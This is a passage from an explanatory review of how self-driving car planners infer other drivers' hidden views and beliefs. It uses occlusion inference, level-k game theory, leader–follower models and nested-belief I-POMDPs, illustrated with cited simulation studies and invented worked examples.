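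The result shows that inferring another driver's false belief can give a car enough time to stop. It is weaker evidence that this would work with real drivers, because the simulated driver noticed things at exactly the rate the program assumed. The model also has no variable for driving style, so the program never had to distinguish a driver who hadn't seen the ego car from one who had seen it and pulled out anyway. Comparing the program with a planner that predicted goals but not beliefs would have been a harder test.

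### Seeing round corners through other drivers

An observer can also use a driver's reaction to work out whether there is an object, instead of using a known object to work out whether the driver has seen it. A driver waiting behind Green can't see Red past the building. If Green stops when the road ahead looks empty, the driver behind can guess that something is coming.

This idea usually goes by the name "people as sensors", from *People as Sensors* by Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017). Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, call it social perception and extend it to facts about groups, such as how fast local traffic normally moves. Wang and colleagues use "social perception" as psychologists do, to mean understanding a person's motives and attitudes from their behaviour.

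People are good at this kind of inference. In Baker and colleagues' second experiment, participants knew that the searcher liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A or B might be closed. In one scene the searcher saw the northern cart, went to look at the western one, then returned to the northern one. Participants concluded that B was in the north, A was in the west and C was in the east. If the western cart had been C, the searcher would have gone on to look for A, so the western cart must have been A, and it must have been closed. A formula based only on the direction of movement had a correlation of 0.61 with people's answers, much lower than the full model's.

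On a road, the observer still has to decide how to respond to the hidden object. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) contains two junction scenes in which a building blocks the ego car's view and another car stops on the main road. In one, the ego car infers that a vehicle is coming from the hidden side and gives way to it. In the other, the ego car infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking the stopped car's path, and turns into the gap the stopped car has left.

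The stopped driver's goal also affects the inference. Suppose a car stops on the main road, and its driver may want to go straight on or turn across the oncoming lane, which the observer can't see. The observer thinks the two goals are equally likely and gives a hidden oncoming car a probability of 0.1 (these numbers are also invented).

| Driver's goal | Hidden oncoming car? | Starting belief | Chance of stopping | Belief after the stop |
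|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn across the lane | Yes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Turn across the lane | No | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Straight on | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Straight on | No | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The stop raises the probability of a hidden car from 0.10 to 0.41. If the driver then signals a turn and the observer treats the signal as certain, the probability becomes 0.50. If the observer instead learns that the driver is going straight, it returns to 0.10. The goal and the hidden car were independent before the stop but not after it, so an observer who estimated them separately and multiplied the results would get 0.32 for the first row instead of 0.39.

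Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, built this dependence into a system called GOFI, which applies IGP2's comparison of journeys to every combination of a goal and a set of hidden objects. They tested it in four simulated scenes, each with one hidden object and one visible car that had two possible goals. In one scene, the visible car slowed because of a stopped car round the corner, and slowing also made it look as if it was preparing to turn. A version that considered only goals became confident in the wrong goal, but GOFI did not.

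GOFI also had fewer collisions in all four scenes than the version that considered only goals, and fewer than a planner that used only the most likely explanation. When the ego car could eventually see the hidden object directly, GOFI avoided every collision in the three scenes tested. But the number of plans it needs grows quickly. Five possible hiding places give 32 combinations of hidden objects, and with two goals GOFI would need 128 plans for each visible car.

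Recorded traffic is much harder. In *Don't double it*, Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) used recorded drives from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to train a neural network to locate road users hidden from the ego car, given one second of everybody else's movement. They scored guessing as 0 and a perfect answer as 1, and accepted locations within two metres. The network scored 0.40 when nearby road users blocked none of the view and 0.28 when all of them could block it. An earlier network scored 0.27 and 0.18. When the earlier network was set to miss few hidden road users, fewer than 2% of the points it marked as occupied really were.

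Part of the new network's score comes from remembering hidden cars that had been visible a moment before. In one of two example scenes, both networks missed a car that had never been in view. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that a driver may slow down for a pedestrian, congestion or a free parking space. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) reports that learned methods still have serious difficulty predicting how hidden road users will move.

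Combining observations of several drivers can help. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, used recordings from a real unsignalised intersection. Their system turns one second of each visible driver's movement into several possible maps of the space ahead of that driver, then merges the maps. In one scene, four visible drivers had all stopped for a car that the ego car couldn't see, and the system correctly marked the hidden car's location as occupied.

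The system classified 72 per cent of the hidden squares on the map correctly, compared with 68 per cent for a version of Afolabi and colleagues' method. For squares that contained something, however, it was correct 66 per cent of the time and the older method 83 per cent, because the older method marked squares as occupied more readily. Merging the maps also has a weakness similar to the problem with Red's two half-seconds. If three of four drivers stopped only because the first one did, they add little evidence, but a method that treats them as separate sensors will count all four.

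Sun and colleagues simulated how inferring what another driver has seen helps a planner. A self-driving car approached a crossing beside a human driver, whose car blocked its view of any pedestrian. When the human driver slowed, the self-driving car's estimated probability of a pedestrian rose quickly and it prepared to stop. A planner that ignored the possibility of a hidden pedestrian braked hard once it saw the pedestrian but failed to yield. When there was no pedestrian and the human driver kept going, the self-driving car maintained its speed, while a cautious planner slowed unnecessarily. The simulation covered a single scene, in which the human driver had a clear view.

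In the original study, Afolabi and colleagues first had five people drive towards a crosswalk in a simulator, where a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop in half of the runs. Over 1,440 encounters, a map that used the driver's behaviour had an average error of 0.169, compared with 1.085 for a standard map, which has no information about the hidden area. They then used 346 video clips of real streets to measure how much probability their method gave to the pedestrian's true position. Without any information about the driver, this probability was 0.064.

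| What the driver was doing | Probability given to the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car was good evidence of a pedestrian, but a fast car was worse than no evidence because it led the method to almost rule out the place where the pedestrian was. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this to missing context and too few examples of cars moving at a steady speed. But a driver may also keep going because they haven't seen the pedestrian, or because they have and don't intend to stop. Anyone who took Red's steady speed as a sign that the road ahead was clear would make the same mistake about Green.

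## Level-k reasoning: responding to a driver who reasons one step less

Red may also be holding its speed because it has seen Green and expects Green to wait. Green will wait if it thinks Red will keep coming, and Red will keep coming if it thinks Green knows that. Level-k reasoning breaks this circle by giving each driver a fixed number of steps of reasoning.

Level-k reasoning comes from experimental economics. Li (2021) credits it to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson (1994, 1995) and Rosemarie Nagel (1995) in the doctoral dissertation *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*. Nagel studied a guessing game in which every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds, a player who thinks the others choose at random expects an average of 50 and answers 33. A player who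 expects everyone else to answer 33 answers 22. Endless reasoning leads to 0, but most people stop after a step or two, so a player who answers 0 usually loses.

A level-0 driver follows a fixed, simple rule and doesn't try to predict anyone. A level-1 driver assumes that all the others are level 0 and chooses the best action on that assumption. In general:

level-k action of driver i = the action a that maximises Rᵢ(s, a, the level-(k−1) actions of everyone else)

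Here s is the state and Rᵢ is driver i's reward. Level-k drivers always believe that the other drivers reason exactly one step less than they do.

### Go or yield

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing together, and each must either go or yield. The table shows invented rewards for one driver. Yielding to a car that goes is worth 5 because the crossing is then clear, but if both drivers yield, they gain nothing.

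| | The other driver goes | The other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −100 | 10 |
| Yield | 5 | 0 |

Suppose a level-0 driver always goes. A level-1 driver expects the other car to go and yields, because yielding has a payoff of 5 and going has a payoff of −100. A level-2 driver expects the other car to yield and goes, because going has a payoff of 10 and yielding has a payoff of 0. The choices keep alternating at higher levels, with odd-level drivers yielding and even-level drivers going.

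When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-1 driver yields, the level-2 driver goes, and both get through. Two level-1 drivers stall because each expects the other to go. Two level-2 drivers crash because each expects the other to yield, and going is the right choice given that false belief. Reasoning one step further doesn't help if both do it, since two level-3 drivers stall again. Two drivers pass safely only when their levels differ by an odd number.

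The standard alternative is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions or policies in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own:

Rᵢ(aᵢ*, aⱼ*) ≥ Rᵢ(a, aⱼ*) for each driver i and every alternative action a

This game has two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other yields, but the drivers cannot tell from the game alone which one they are in. In a third, called a mixed equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the other driver goes with probability p, going is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p and yielding is worth 5p. These values are equal at p = 10/115, or about 0.087. When both drivers go with that probability, they crash about 0.8 per cent of the time, one goes and the other yields 16 per cent of the time, and both yield 83 per cent of the time. If the drivers tried again with the same probabilities whenever both yielded, about one meeting in 22 would end in a crash.

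Engineers use both approaches. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, covers several methods based on level-k and one that computes a mixed equilibrium to settle the crossing order at uncontrolled junctions. Game theorists call the game in the table Chicken. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), a controlled experiment with a real vehicle, found that pedestrians' choices fit Sequential Chicken, a version that the two sides replay as they get closer. Their yielding rate followed the S-shaped curve that the model predicts. But a softmax rule also produces an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone can't distinguish equilibrium play from a step or two of noisy reasoning.

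### What level 0 does

Everything above level 0 depends on the level-0 rule. With the same rewards, a different rule can reverse every level.

| Level-0 rule | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go | Yield | Go | Yield |
| Always yield | Go | Yield | Go |
| Toss a coin | Yield | Go | Yield |
| Go one time in twenty | Go | Yield | Go |

Going and yielding are equally good when the other driver has a 0.087 probability of going. If level-0 drivers go 9 per cent of the time, a level-1 driver yields, so a level-2 driver goes. If level-0 drivers go 8 per cent of the time, a level-1 driver goes, so a level-2 driver yields.

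Researchers at the University of Michigan, working with Bilkent University in Ankara, have used opposite level-0 rules for different roads. At intersections, a level-0 car in Tian and colleagues' simulator plans its best route as if every other car were standing still. If Green is level 0, Green treats Red as a car parked 20 metres up the road and pulls out. Tian and colleagues therefore describe level 0 as aggressive, level 1 as cautious and level 2 as aggressive again.

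In Li's highway model, level-0 cars brake for a slower car ahead, otherwise hold their speed, and never accelerate or change lanes. A level-1 car that learns to drive among these timid cars drives more boldly. In one of Li's simulated scenes, a level-2 car with an empty lane ahead holds its speed in case the car beside it cuts in, whereas a level-1 car would accelerate. "Level 1" therefore means a cautious driver in one model and a comparatively bold one in the other, so a claim that people are "mostly level 1" means little unless it specifies the level-0 rule.

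### Other models of the other driver

The level-2 crash depends on a level-2 driver being certain that the other is level 1. In a cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k driver instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels:

level-k action = the action a that maximises the sum over j < k of gₖ(j) × R(a, the level-j action)

gₖ(j) = f(j) ÷ (f(0) + … + f(k − 1))

Here f(j) is the share of all drivers who are level j. Researchers often use a Poisson distribution for it, f(j) = e^(−τ) τʲ ÷ j!, where τ is the average number of steps. If τ = 1.5 and level-0 drivers always go, a level-2 driver thinks 40 per cent of the others are level 0 and 60 per cent are level 1. Going is then worth −34 and yielding 2, so the level-2 driver yields.

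Drivers at every higher level also yield, because level-0 drivers make up 22 per cent of the population and going is the better choice only if fewer than 8.7 per cent of the other drivers will go. Two level-2 drivers no longer crash, but when any two drivers above level 0 meet, both now yield, so neither goes.

Quantal level-k models keep the assumption that others are one level lower and add mistakes, using the softmax rule from goal recognition:

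Pₖ(a) = exp(β × R(a, Pₖ₋₁)) ÷ (the sum of exp(β × R(a′, Pₖ₋₁)) over every action a′)

R(a, Pₖ₋₁) is the expected reward of a when the other driver acts with the probabilities of level k − 1. With β = 0.1, a level-1 driver wrongly goes about three times in 100,000, because going lowers its expected reward by 105. A level-2 driver wrongly yields 27 per cent of the time, because yielding lowers its expected reward by only 10. Two level-2 drivers therefore crash 53 per cent of the time, whereas without these mistakes they would always crash. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) combines the mixture of levels with softmax mistakes to model a car and a pedestrian at an unsignalised intersection. The car also updates its estimate of how rational the pedestrian is as it watches them.

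A leader–follower model, also called a Stackelberg game, gives the drivers different roles. The leader chooses first, knowing how the follower will respond:

leader's action = the action a that maximises R_L(a, F(a)), where F(a) is the follower's best response to a

In the go-or-yield game, the leader goes and the follower yields, so they never crash or stall as long as they agree on who is leading. They crash if both think they are leading and stall if both think they are following. The drivers now have to agree on roles instead of guessing each other's level, and traffic law can help them agree.

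### Computing a level-k driver

A real driver makes many small choices in a row instead of choosing once between going and yielding, so a level-k policy has to cover a whole stretch of driving. Researchers compute the levels in order because each one is a response to the level below.

Li did this for highways with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The simulated road was a one-kilometre, three-lane loop with up to 30 cars. Li first gave every car but one the level-0 rule and trained the remaining car over thousands of drives of up to 200 seconds. After each second, the program raised the estimated value of actions that had led to more reward and shifted the car's policy towards them. Once the policy stopped improving, Li called it level 1, gave it to all the other cars, and trained a new car among them to get level 2.

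Each driver saw only rough facts about nearby cars, such as whether the one ahead was close, at medium distance or far, and whether it was getting closer. These facts could still combine into 177,147 possible observations. For those the learner met too rarely to learn from, it used the level-0 action.

More steps of reasoning didn't make the cars safer. Li put each kind of car into traffic that was 10 per cent level 0, 60 per cent level 1 and 30 per cent level 2, and counted the drives in which it came dangerously close to another car. Level 0 had the fewest such drives, because it never accelerates or changes lanes. Level 1 had the most. It had trained only among level-0 cars, while level 2 had trained among level-1 cars, which change lanes and speed up.

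At intersections the number of possible situations was too large for this approach, so Tian and colleagues used search. A car chooses one of six actions every quarter of a second: hold speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard, turn left or turn right. It plans four actions ahead, which makes 6⁴ = 1,296 possible sequences, and the search scores each one:

score = the sum over τ = 0 to 3 of 0.8^τ × R(own state, other cars' states, own action, other cars' level-(k−1) actions)

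The reward R falls by 1,000 for a likely collision, 500 for leaving the road, 100 for crowding another car and 50 for straying into the wrong lane. It also falls by 5 for each metre from the target and rises by 1 for each metre per second of speed. The car carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

For three cars and levels 0 to 2, level-k reasoning takes at most nine searches, which together check fewer than 12,000 sequences. There are more than two billion combinations of the three cars' sequences, but level-k reasoning avoids checking them all because each search treats the other cars' behaviour as fixed.

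The search is still too slow for thousands of test drives, so Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to copy it. If the network had learned only from drives that the search controlled, its training data would not have shown how to recover from a mistake, and a small error could have led to a bigger one. In one run, a car controlled by a network trained this way failed to steer far enough right to get round the central island of a roundabout. They therefore let the network drive, ran the search on each situation it reached, and added the cases where the two disagreed to the training data. The final network chose the same action as the search in 97.8 per cent of test cases. At four decisions a second, that is roughly one different choice every 11 seconds.

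In this model, cars never exceed 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and plan only one second ahead. A car at that speed can stop in one second by braking hard, but Red, at 8 metres per second, would need 1.6 seconds, so it couldn't tell from a one-second plan whether it would stop in time. Cars also choose from only six coarse actions. *A Cognitive Hierarchical Framework for Multivehicle Collision-Free Traffic Management of Unregulated Intersections* (Eganov, 2025) lets level-k cars choose from a continuous range of controls, and tests the method on two cars arriving at a crossroads together. *CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) starts from level-k policies learned by reinforcement learning, then adjusts them with supervised training to get a wider range of humanlike driving styles.

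### When levels clash at an intersection

Tian and colleagues simulated these cars at a four-way intersection, a T-intersection and a roundabout, and the results resemble those of the go-or-yield game. In their three-car demonstrations, three level-1 cars all yielded at the T-intersection and got stuck, while three level-2 cars collided at every type of junction. One level-2 car and two level-1 cars got through.

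They chose those starting positions to show the failures, but cars with matched levels don't always fail. They also ran 2,000 simulations of each combination with random starting positions, counting a success when the ego car neither crashed nor got stuck. Success became less common as they added cars, whatever the levels. The ego car succeeded least often when it was a level-2 car among other level-2 cars, and most often when it was a level-1 car among level-2 cars or a level-2 car among level-1 cars. It succeeded more often at roundabouts than at the other junctions.

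Tian and colleagues want the level-2 crashes in their simulator because it is meant for testing self-driving software. Two drivers who each reasonably expect the other to yield are a more realistic hazard than a car that behaves at random.

One test of this used a simple self-driving car that yields to any car on a conflicting path within a set distance. Among 15 level-1 cars, it did well with a distance of 6 to 7.5 metres, because they nearly always gave way. Among level-2 cars, the same setting caused many collisions. Distances between 7.5 and 11 metres were worst in every kind of traffic, because the car was then neither bold enough nor cautious enough. Distances between 11.5 and 13 metres worked well in every kind of traffic. An engineer who had tested the car only against level-1 drivers could have chosen a dangerous setting.

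More caution wasn't always safer either. With the distance set at 14 metres, the car stopped inside a roundabout to yield to a car that was still well away. A level-2 car coming from its left hit it, having expected it to keep moving.

A self-driving car can avoid some of these failures by estimating each driver's level from their movement and responding to that level. *Scalable Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Self-Driving Cars at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) likewise predicts drivers' types because a planner that assumes the wrong level may choose an unsafe action.

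Tian and colleagues also compared their simulated cars with recordings from a real T-intersection. They reproduced one scene with a level-2 car and a level-1 car, and another with a level-2 car and two level-1 cars. This is weak evidence that the real drivers reasoned that way, because whenever one driver goes and another waits, an analyst can label them level 2 and level 1 afterwards.

### Who has the right of way

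Level-k models don't represent right of way. A level-1 driver yields because they expect the other driver to go, even when the level-1 driver legally has priority. Li therefore used level-k for highways, where a driver's style strongly affects their behavior, and a leader–follower model for intersections, where drivers mostly follow right-of-way rules.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, assign the roles to each pair of cars as follows:

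1. If both cars have entered the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. Otherwise, the one closer to the entrance leads.
3. If they are level and come from neighbouring roads, the one on the right leads.
4. If that doesn't settle it, a car going straight on leads a car that is turning.

Drivers react with a delay, so the follower can't wait to see what the leader does. The model has the follower choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and the leader plans for that choice. In the go-or-yield game, the follower's worst outcome is −100 if it goes and 0 if it yields, so it yields and the leader goes. A car facing several others scores each action against each of them separately and judges the action by its lowest score.

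When four cars arrive together from four roads, each has another car on its right, so they all stop. Human drivers usually resolve this when one of them edges forward. In the simulation, each stuck car has a 25 per cent chance of edging forward every second, provided it wouldn't hit a car that stayed put. If all four are free to move, there is a 42 per cent chance each second that exactly one does and a 26 per cent chance that two or more do. Most of the collisions in the simulations happened when cars edged forward at the same moment.

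Li and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each combination of roads and cars. With two or four cars, there were no crashes or deadlocks at three-way and four-way intersections. With up to ten cars, more than 90 per cent of runs at these intersections succeeded, compared with 84 per cent for ten cars at five-way intersections. For six cars at a four-way intersection, about 3 per cent of runs failed, compared with almost half under an earlier model in which drivers chose "stop" or "go" from a table of rewards.

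The computation needed to choose an action grows only in proportion to the number of cars, because each car considers the others one at a time. But a level-k car that doesn't know the others' levels has to consider every possible combination of levels, which is 19,683 for three levels and nine other cars.

In one simulation, level-k reasoning led a blue car to misread why a red car had stopped. The blue car wanted to turn left, and the red car on its right, also turning left, had priority over it. The red car stopped to let a green car go first, as the rules required. The blue car used level-k reasoning and estimated the others' levels as it went. Because a level-k model can only explain yielding as caution, the blue car took the stop as a sign of a cautious driver and went ahead of the red car.

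### A cautious level 0

*Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses level-k reasoning to control cars rather than to imitate people. It replaces the careless level-0 driver with a cautious plan that every car computes as a starting point. Each car then plans at level 1 or level 2, depending on how complicated its surroundings are, and responds only to lower-level cars whose paths will cross its own at about the same time. Its tree search tries promising sequences of actions instead of checking them all.

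They tested it at an intersection where every car starts the same distance from the centre, so none has a natural claim to go first. Four cars all turn left in one test, while the other has eight cars, four turning left and four going straight.

| Planner | Collisions, four cars | Collisions, eight cars | Cars that arrived, eight cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader–follower | 18.2% | 47.8% | 34.7% |
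| Nash equilibrium | 14.1% | 35.2% | 53.1% |
| Tree search without level-k | 10.7% | 21.6% | 65.1% |
| Tree search with level-k | 0% | 0% | 95.3% |

The level-k planner was also the fastest, taking 21 milliseconds per decision with four cars and 61 with eight. The leader–follower planner's high collision rate is consistent with the 2019 results, because no car has a reason to lead when the start is perfectly symmetrical. Li and colleagues' cars got through a similar eight-car test because one of them edged forward.

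Lin and colleagues attribute the safety to the starting plan, arguing that each level inherits the caution of the one below. But in the go-or-yield game, the best response to a driver who always yields is to go, which suggests that caution doesn't always carry over. Their planner also discards every action predicted to lead to a collision, about 70 per cent of them, before it compares the rest. The tests don't separate the effect of this filter from that of level-k reasoning. Lin and colleagues describe ten trials of the four-car test, which is too few to rule out an occasional crash.

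The problem is easier when one program controls all the cars, because it can assign neighbouring cars different levels so that one goes and the other yields. It can't assign levels to human drivers.

Lin and colleagues also assume that every car can see every other car, as do Tian and colleagues. Li and colleagues' drivers ignore cars more than 30 metres away, but buildings never block their view. At the corner where Green and Red meet, the leader–follower rules would make Green the leader because it is closer to the intersection, and Green would pull out, expecting Red to yield. A level-k Green that watched Red hold its speed would probably decide that Red was an aggressive driver, and wait. Waiting is the right action, but Green would be wrong about why Red held its speed. An aggressive Red that saw Green pull out anyway would plan again a quarter of a second later and could brake. The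 real Red would keep coming because it doesn't know that Green is there, and none of the levels describes a driver like that.

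## Nested beliefs: modelling what another driver thinks about you

Level-k models can't describe Red because they nest policies, and each policy usually takes the true positions of all the cars as its input. So a level-k driver can be wrong about what another car will do, but not about whether it is there.

To describe Red, a model has to give each driver a separate view of the scene and let the other drivers form beliefs about that view. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced the standard framework for this, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP). In an I-POMDP, Red's beliefs and goals are part of the hidden state that Green tries to infer.

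### Beliefs inside beliefs

The hidden state in an I-POMDP is called an interactive state. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, define it one level at a time. For a driver who is modelling one other driver:

level-0 interactive state = s

level-ℓ interactive state = (s, the other driver's belief at level ℓ−1, the other driver's goal)

Here s is the physical state, such as the cars' positions and speeds. The other driver's belief at level ℓ−1 is a probability distribution over that driver's own interactive states at level ℓ−1. At level 1, the other driver has beliefs only about s. At level 2, the other driver also has beliefs about the first driver's goal and the first driver's belief about s.

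One of Green's level-1 hypotheses might be that Red is 20 metres away, is travelling at 8 metres per second, believes with probability 0.99 that the road is empty, and wants to go straight on. Green's belief is a probability distribution over many hypotheses like this.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's original version is more general. Their model of the other agent can include what that agent can do, what it can observe, what it prefers and how far ahead it plans. The model can also be a simple mechanism with no beliefs, such as an agent that acts at random.

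*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) implements nested beliefs in the video game Minecraft. Each character has a private copy of the game world that changes only when the character sees something change. Inside that copy, every other character has a copy too. In one test, Sally puts a diamond in the left-hand box, walks away, and sees Anne move it to the right-hand box. An observer sees Anne move the diamond but can't see where Sally went. The observer's copy of Sally's world still has the diamond on the left, so the observer reasonably but wrongly predicts that Sally will open the left-hand box. Green could make the same mistake about Red, for instance if Red glanced to the right while Green was watching the road.

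Each copy in *BeliefNest* contains a single version of the world, with no probabilities, whereas an I-POMDP can represent Green being 60 per cent sure that Red hasn't looked.

### Why inference needs planning, and planning needs inference

Green updates its belief after every action and observation, as in a POMDP, but the update has two extra parts. Write b for Red's belief, g for Red's goal and a for Red's action:

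new belief in (s′, b′, g) ∝ the sum over s, b and a of: (old belief in (s, b, g)) × P(a | b, g) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(Green's observation | s′, a) × P(b becomes b′ | s′, a)

What Green sees depends on what Red did, so Green has to weigh each of Red's possible actions separately. Every probability after the first also depends on Green's own action, which is left out of the formula to save space.

The term P(a | b, g) is the probability that Red takes an action, given what Red believes and wants. To calculate it, Green has to solve Red's planning problem. Suppose Red's penalty is 1 for braking and 1,000 for a crash. If Red thinks there is a one-in-10,000 chance that a car will pull out, the expected penalty for holding speed is 0.1, so Red holds speed. If Red has seen Green edging out and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will go, the expected penalty for holding speed is 200, so Red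 brakes. In the first table about Red, the 30 per cent chance that a driver who expected Green to wait would hold speed as Green edged out was an assumption. An I-POMDP computes that figure from Red's belief.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that the other agent always chooses one of its best actions, and give every other action a probability of zero. If Red saw Green but braked half a second late, Green would therefore wrongly conclude that Red was unaware of Green. The softmax rule from goal recognition avoids this by leaving some probability for mistakes.

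The last term, P(b becomes b′ | s′, a), depends on what Red sees next. To compute it, Green has to work out what is in Red's view, then simulate the inference Red would use to update its belief.

Planning requires the same simulation. The value of an action in an I-POMDP is its immediate reward plus the value of the belief that Green will hold afterwards, averaged over what Green might observe. Some of Green's actions matter mostly because they change what Red believes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that an agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something the other can observe, so sounding a horn affects Red's beliefs only if Red hears it.

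Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game in which two players face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. On each turn, a player can open a door or give up a small reward to listen for the tiger, and listening gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time. If either player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door, so anything the players had heard becomes useless. A planner that modelled the other player as noise gave them an 80 per cent chance of listening on every turn. One that tracked the other player's belief gave a 97 per cent chance after a turn of listening, because few people would risk a door after hearing one growl. It also calculated a higher expected reward when it planned two or three turns ahead, though that estimate depends on how accurate its model of the other player is.

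### Why Green honks

Suppose Green has edged half a metre into Red's lane, and a car waiting behind stops it from reversing. If Red knows Green is there, Red will avoid it. If Red is unaware of Green and doesn't react, the chance of a crash is 0.2. Honking makes an unaware driver brake in time with a probability of 0.7. The penalty is 1,000 for a crash and 5 for honking, because honking startles people. All these numbers are invented.

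| Green's probability that Red is unaware | Expected cost of staying silent | Expected cost of honking | Green's best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 120 | 41 | Honk |
| 0.02 | 4 | 6.2 | Stay silent |

The cars are in the same places in both rows. Green honks whenever it believes the probability that Red is unaware is above 0.036, so its action depends on its belief about Red's belief.

A planner whose state left out Red's belief could still store the average chance that drivers brake when they hear a horn. But it would use the same figure whether or not a driver had seen Green, so it would have no more reason to honk at one who hadn't than at one who had.

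The levels in this example are:

- Red is at level 0. Red has a belief about where the cars are, and no beliefs about anybody's mind.
- Green is at level 1. Green has a belief about where the cars are, what Red wants and what Red believes.
- An outside observer who is trying to predict what Green will do is at level 2, because the observer needs a belief about what Green believes about Red's belief.

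Suppose an observer on the pavement sees Red's driver notice Green at the last moment, but knows that Green couldn't have seen this. The observer should still predict that Green will honk, because Green thinks Red is unaware. An observer who relied on what Red actually knows would predict no honk. Jha and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in their three-car simulation.

These levels describe how one person models another, not how clever anyone is. The real Red may be able to think about Green's mind. Level 0 means only that Green's model of Red doesn't include such thinking.

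### The numbers don't match

"Level 1" means something different in each of the main frameworks: level-k, the I-POMDP, the nested MDP and hypergames. The nested MDP, from *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013), takes less computation and assumes that everyone sees everything. In a hypergame, each driver may be playing a different game because each sees different cars. *I Know You Can't See Me* (Kahn, Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) uses hypergames to study blocked views.

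| Framework | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, in Tian and colleagues' intersections | Plans as if other cars were standing still | Responds best to level 0 | Responds best to level 1 |
| Nested MDP | Responds best to a driver who acts at random | Responds best to level 0 | Responds best to a mixture of levels 0 and 1 |
| I-POMDP | Has beliefs about the cars, and treats what other drivers do as noise | Also has beliefs about others' goals and level-0 beliefs | Also has beliefs about others' goals and level-1 beliefs |
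| Hypergame | Everyone sees every car | Each driver plans with the cars they can see and ignores the rest | A driver knows that others see different cars |

In the go-or-yield game, a level-1 driver's choice depends on how the model defines level-0 drivers. In a level-k model where level-0 drivers always go, a level-1 driver yields. In a nested MDP, a level-0 driver yields because it expects the other driver to go half the time, so a level-1 driver goes.

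Red plans as if the hidden road were empty, which is level 0 in an I-POMDP and level 1 in a hypergame. Green is level 1 in an I-POMDP and level 2 in a hypergame. Psychologists count orders of "theory of mind", the ability to reason about other minds. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) calls "I think you believe X" first-order and "I think you think he believes X" second-order, which matches I-POMDP numbering. Sagara and colleagues count the observer's own belief as first-order, so their numbers are one higher. Levels below are I-POMDP levels unless stated otherwise.

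### The argument for nesting

The argument that a driver, or a self-driving car, needs nested beliefs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What drivers do depends on what they believe.
2. Their beliefs sometimes differ from the facts.
3. Some of those beliefs are about the person making the prediction: whether that person is there, and what they are about to do.
4. So a predictor that leaves out other drivers' beliefs about it will make mistakes when drivers misjudge each other.

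Few people would dispute the first premise. The crash figures support the second, because so many of the drivers hadn't looked or hadn't seen. The bus collision in Mountain View illustrates the third, if Google was right that the bus driver expected the car to stay put.

Kahn and colleagues' simulations show how false beliefs about which vehicles are present can cause crashes. They started with recordings of a busy Canadian intersection and added imaginary vehicles that blocked drivers' views. Every simulated driver then planned using only the vehicles they could see. They measured the risk by comparing how close the cars came with how close they would have come if every driver had seen every vehicle. There were two collisions with the recordings alone and 80 with the added vehicles. In 69 of the 80, a driver followed a left-turning vehicle across the intersection without seeing the oncoming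 car it was hiding.

On average, the two cars came into each other's view 1.65 seconds before impact. Drivers typically take 1.3 to 1.5 seconds to respond, so waiting for the other driver to react leaves almost no time. But the simulated drivers were designed to ignore hidden cars, so the study doesn't show how often real drivers ignore them.

The conclusion is valid but narrow. Drivers judge each other correctly most of the time, so a predictor with no model of beliefs could be right in nearly every ordinary encounter. Its mistakes would barely change its average accuracy, but they would be concentrated in dangerous situations. The argument also supports only one level of nesting, because Green needs only level 1 to predict Red. Level 2 is useful when a driver's action depends on what that driver thinks someone else believes, as when the observer predicts Green's honk, or when Green wants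 to know whether Red thinks Green has seen Red.

A predictor can also include hidden facts about a driver without representing the driver's beliefs. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a probability distribution over one hidden parameter of each nearby driver's policy. It updates the distribution with Bayes' rule by comparing the driver's actual acceleration with the acceleration predicted for each parameter value. But the predictions use the true positions of both cars, so no value fits Red unless one of them makes a driver ignore the planner's car. Even that value would describe Red poorly, because Red will react as soon as they look up or hear a horn.

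### Would a simple rule do as well?

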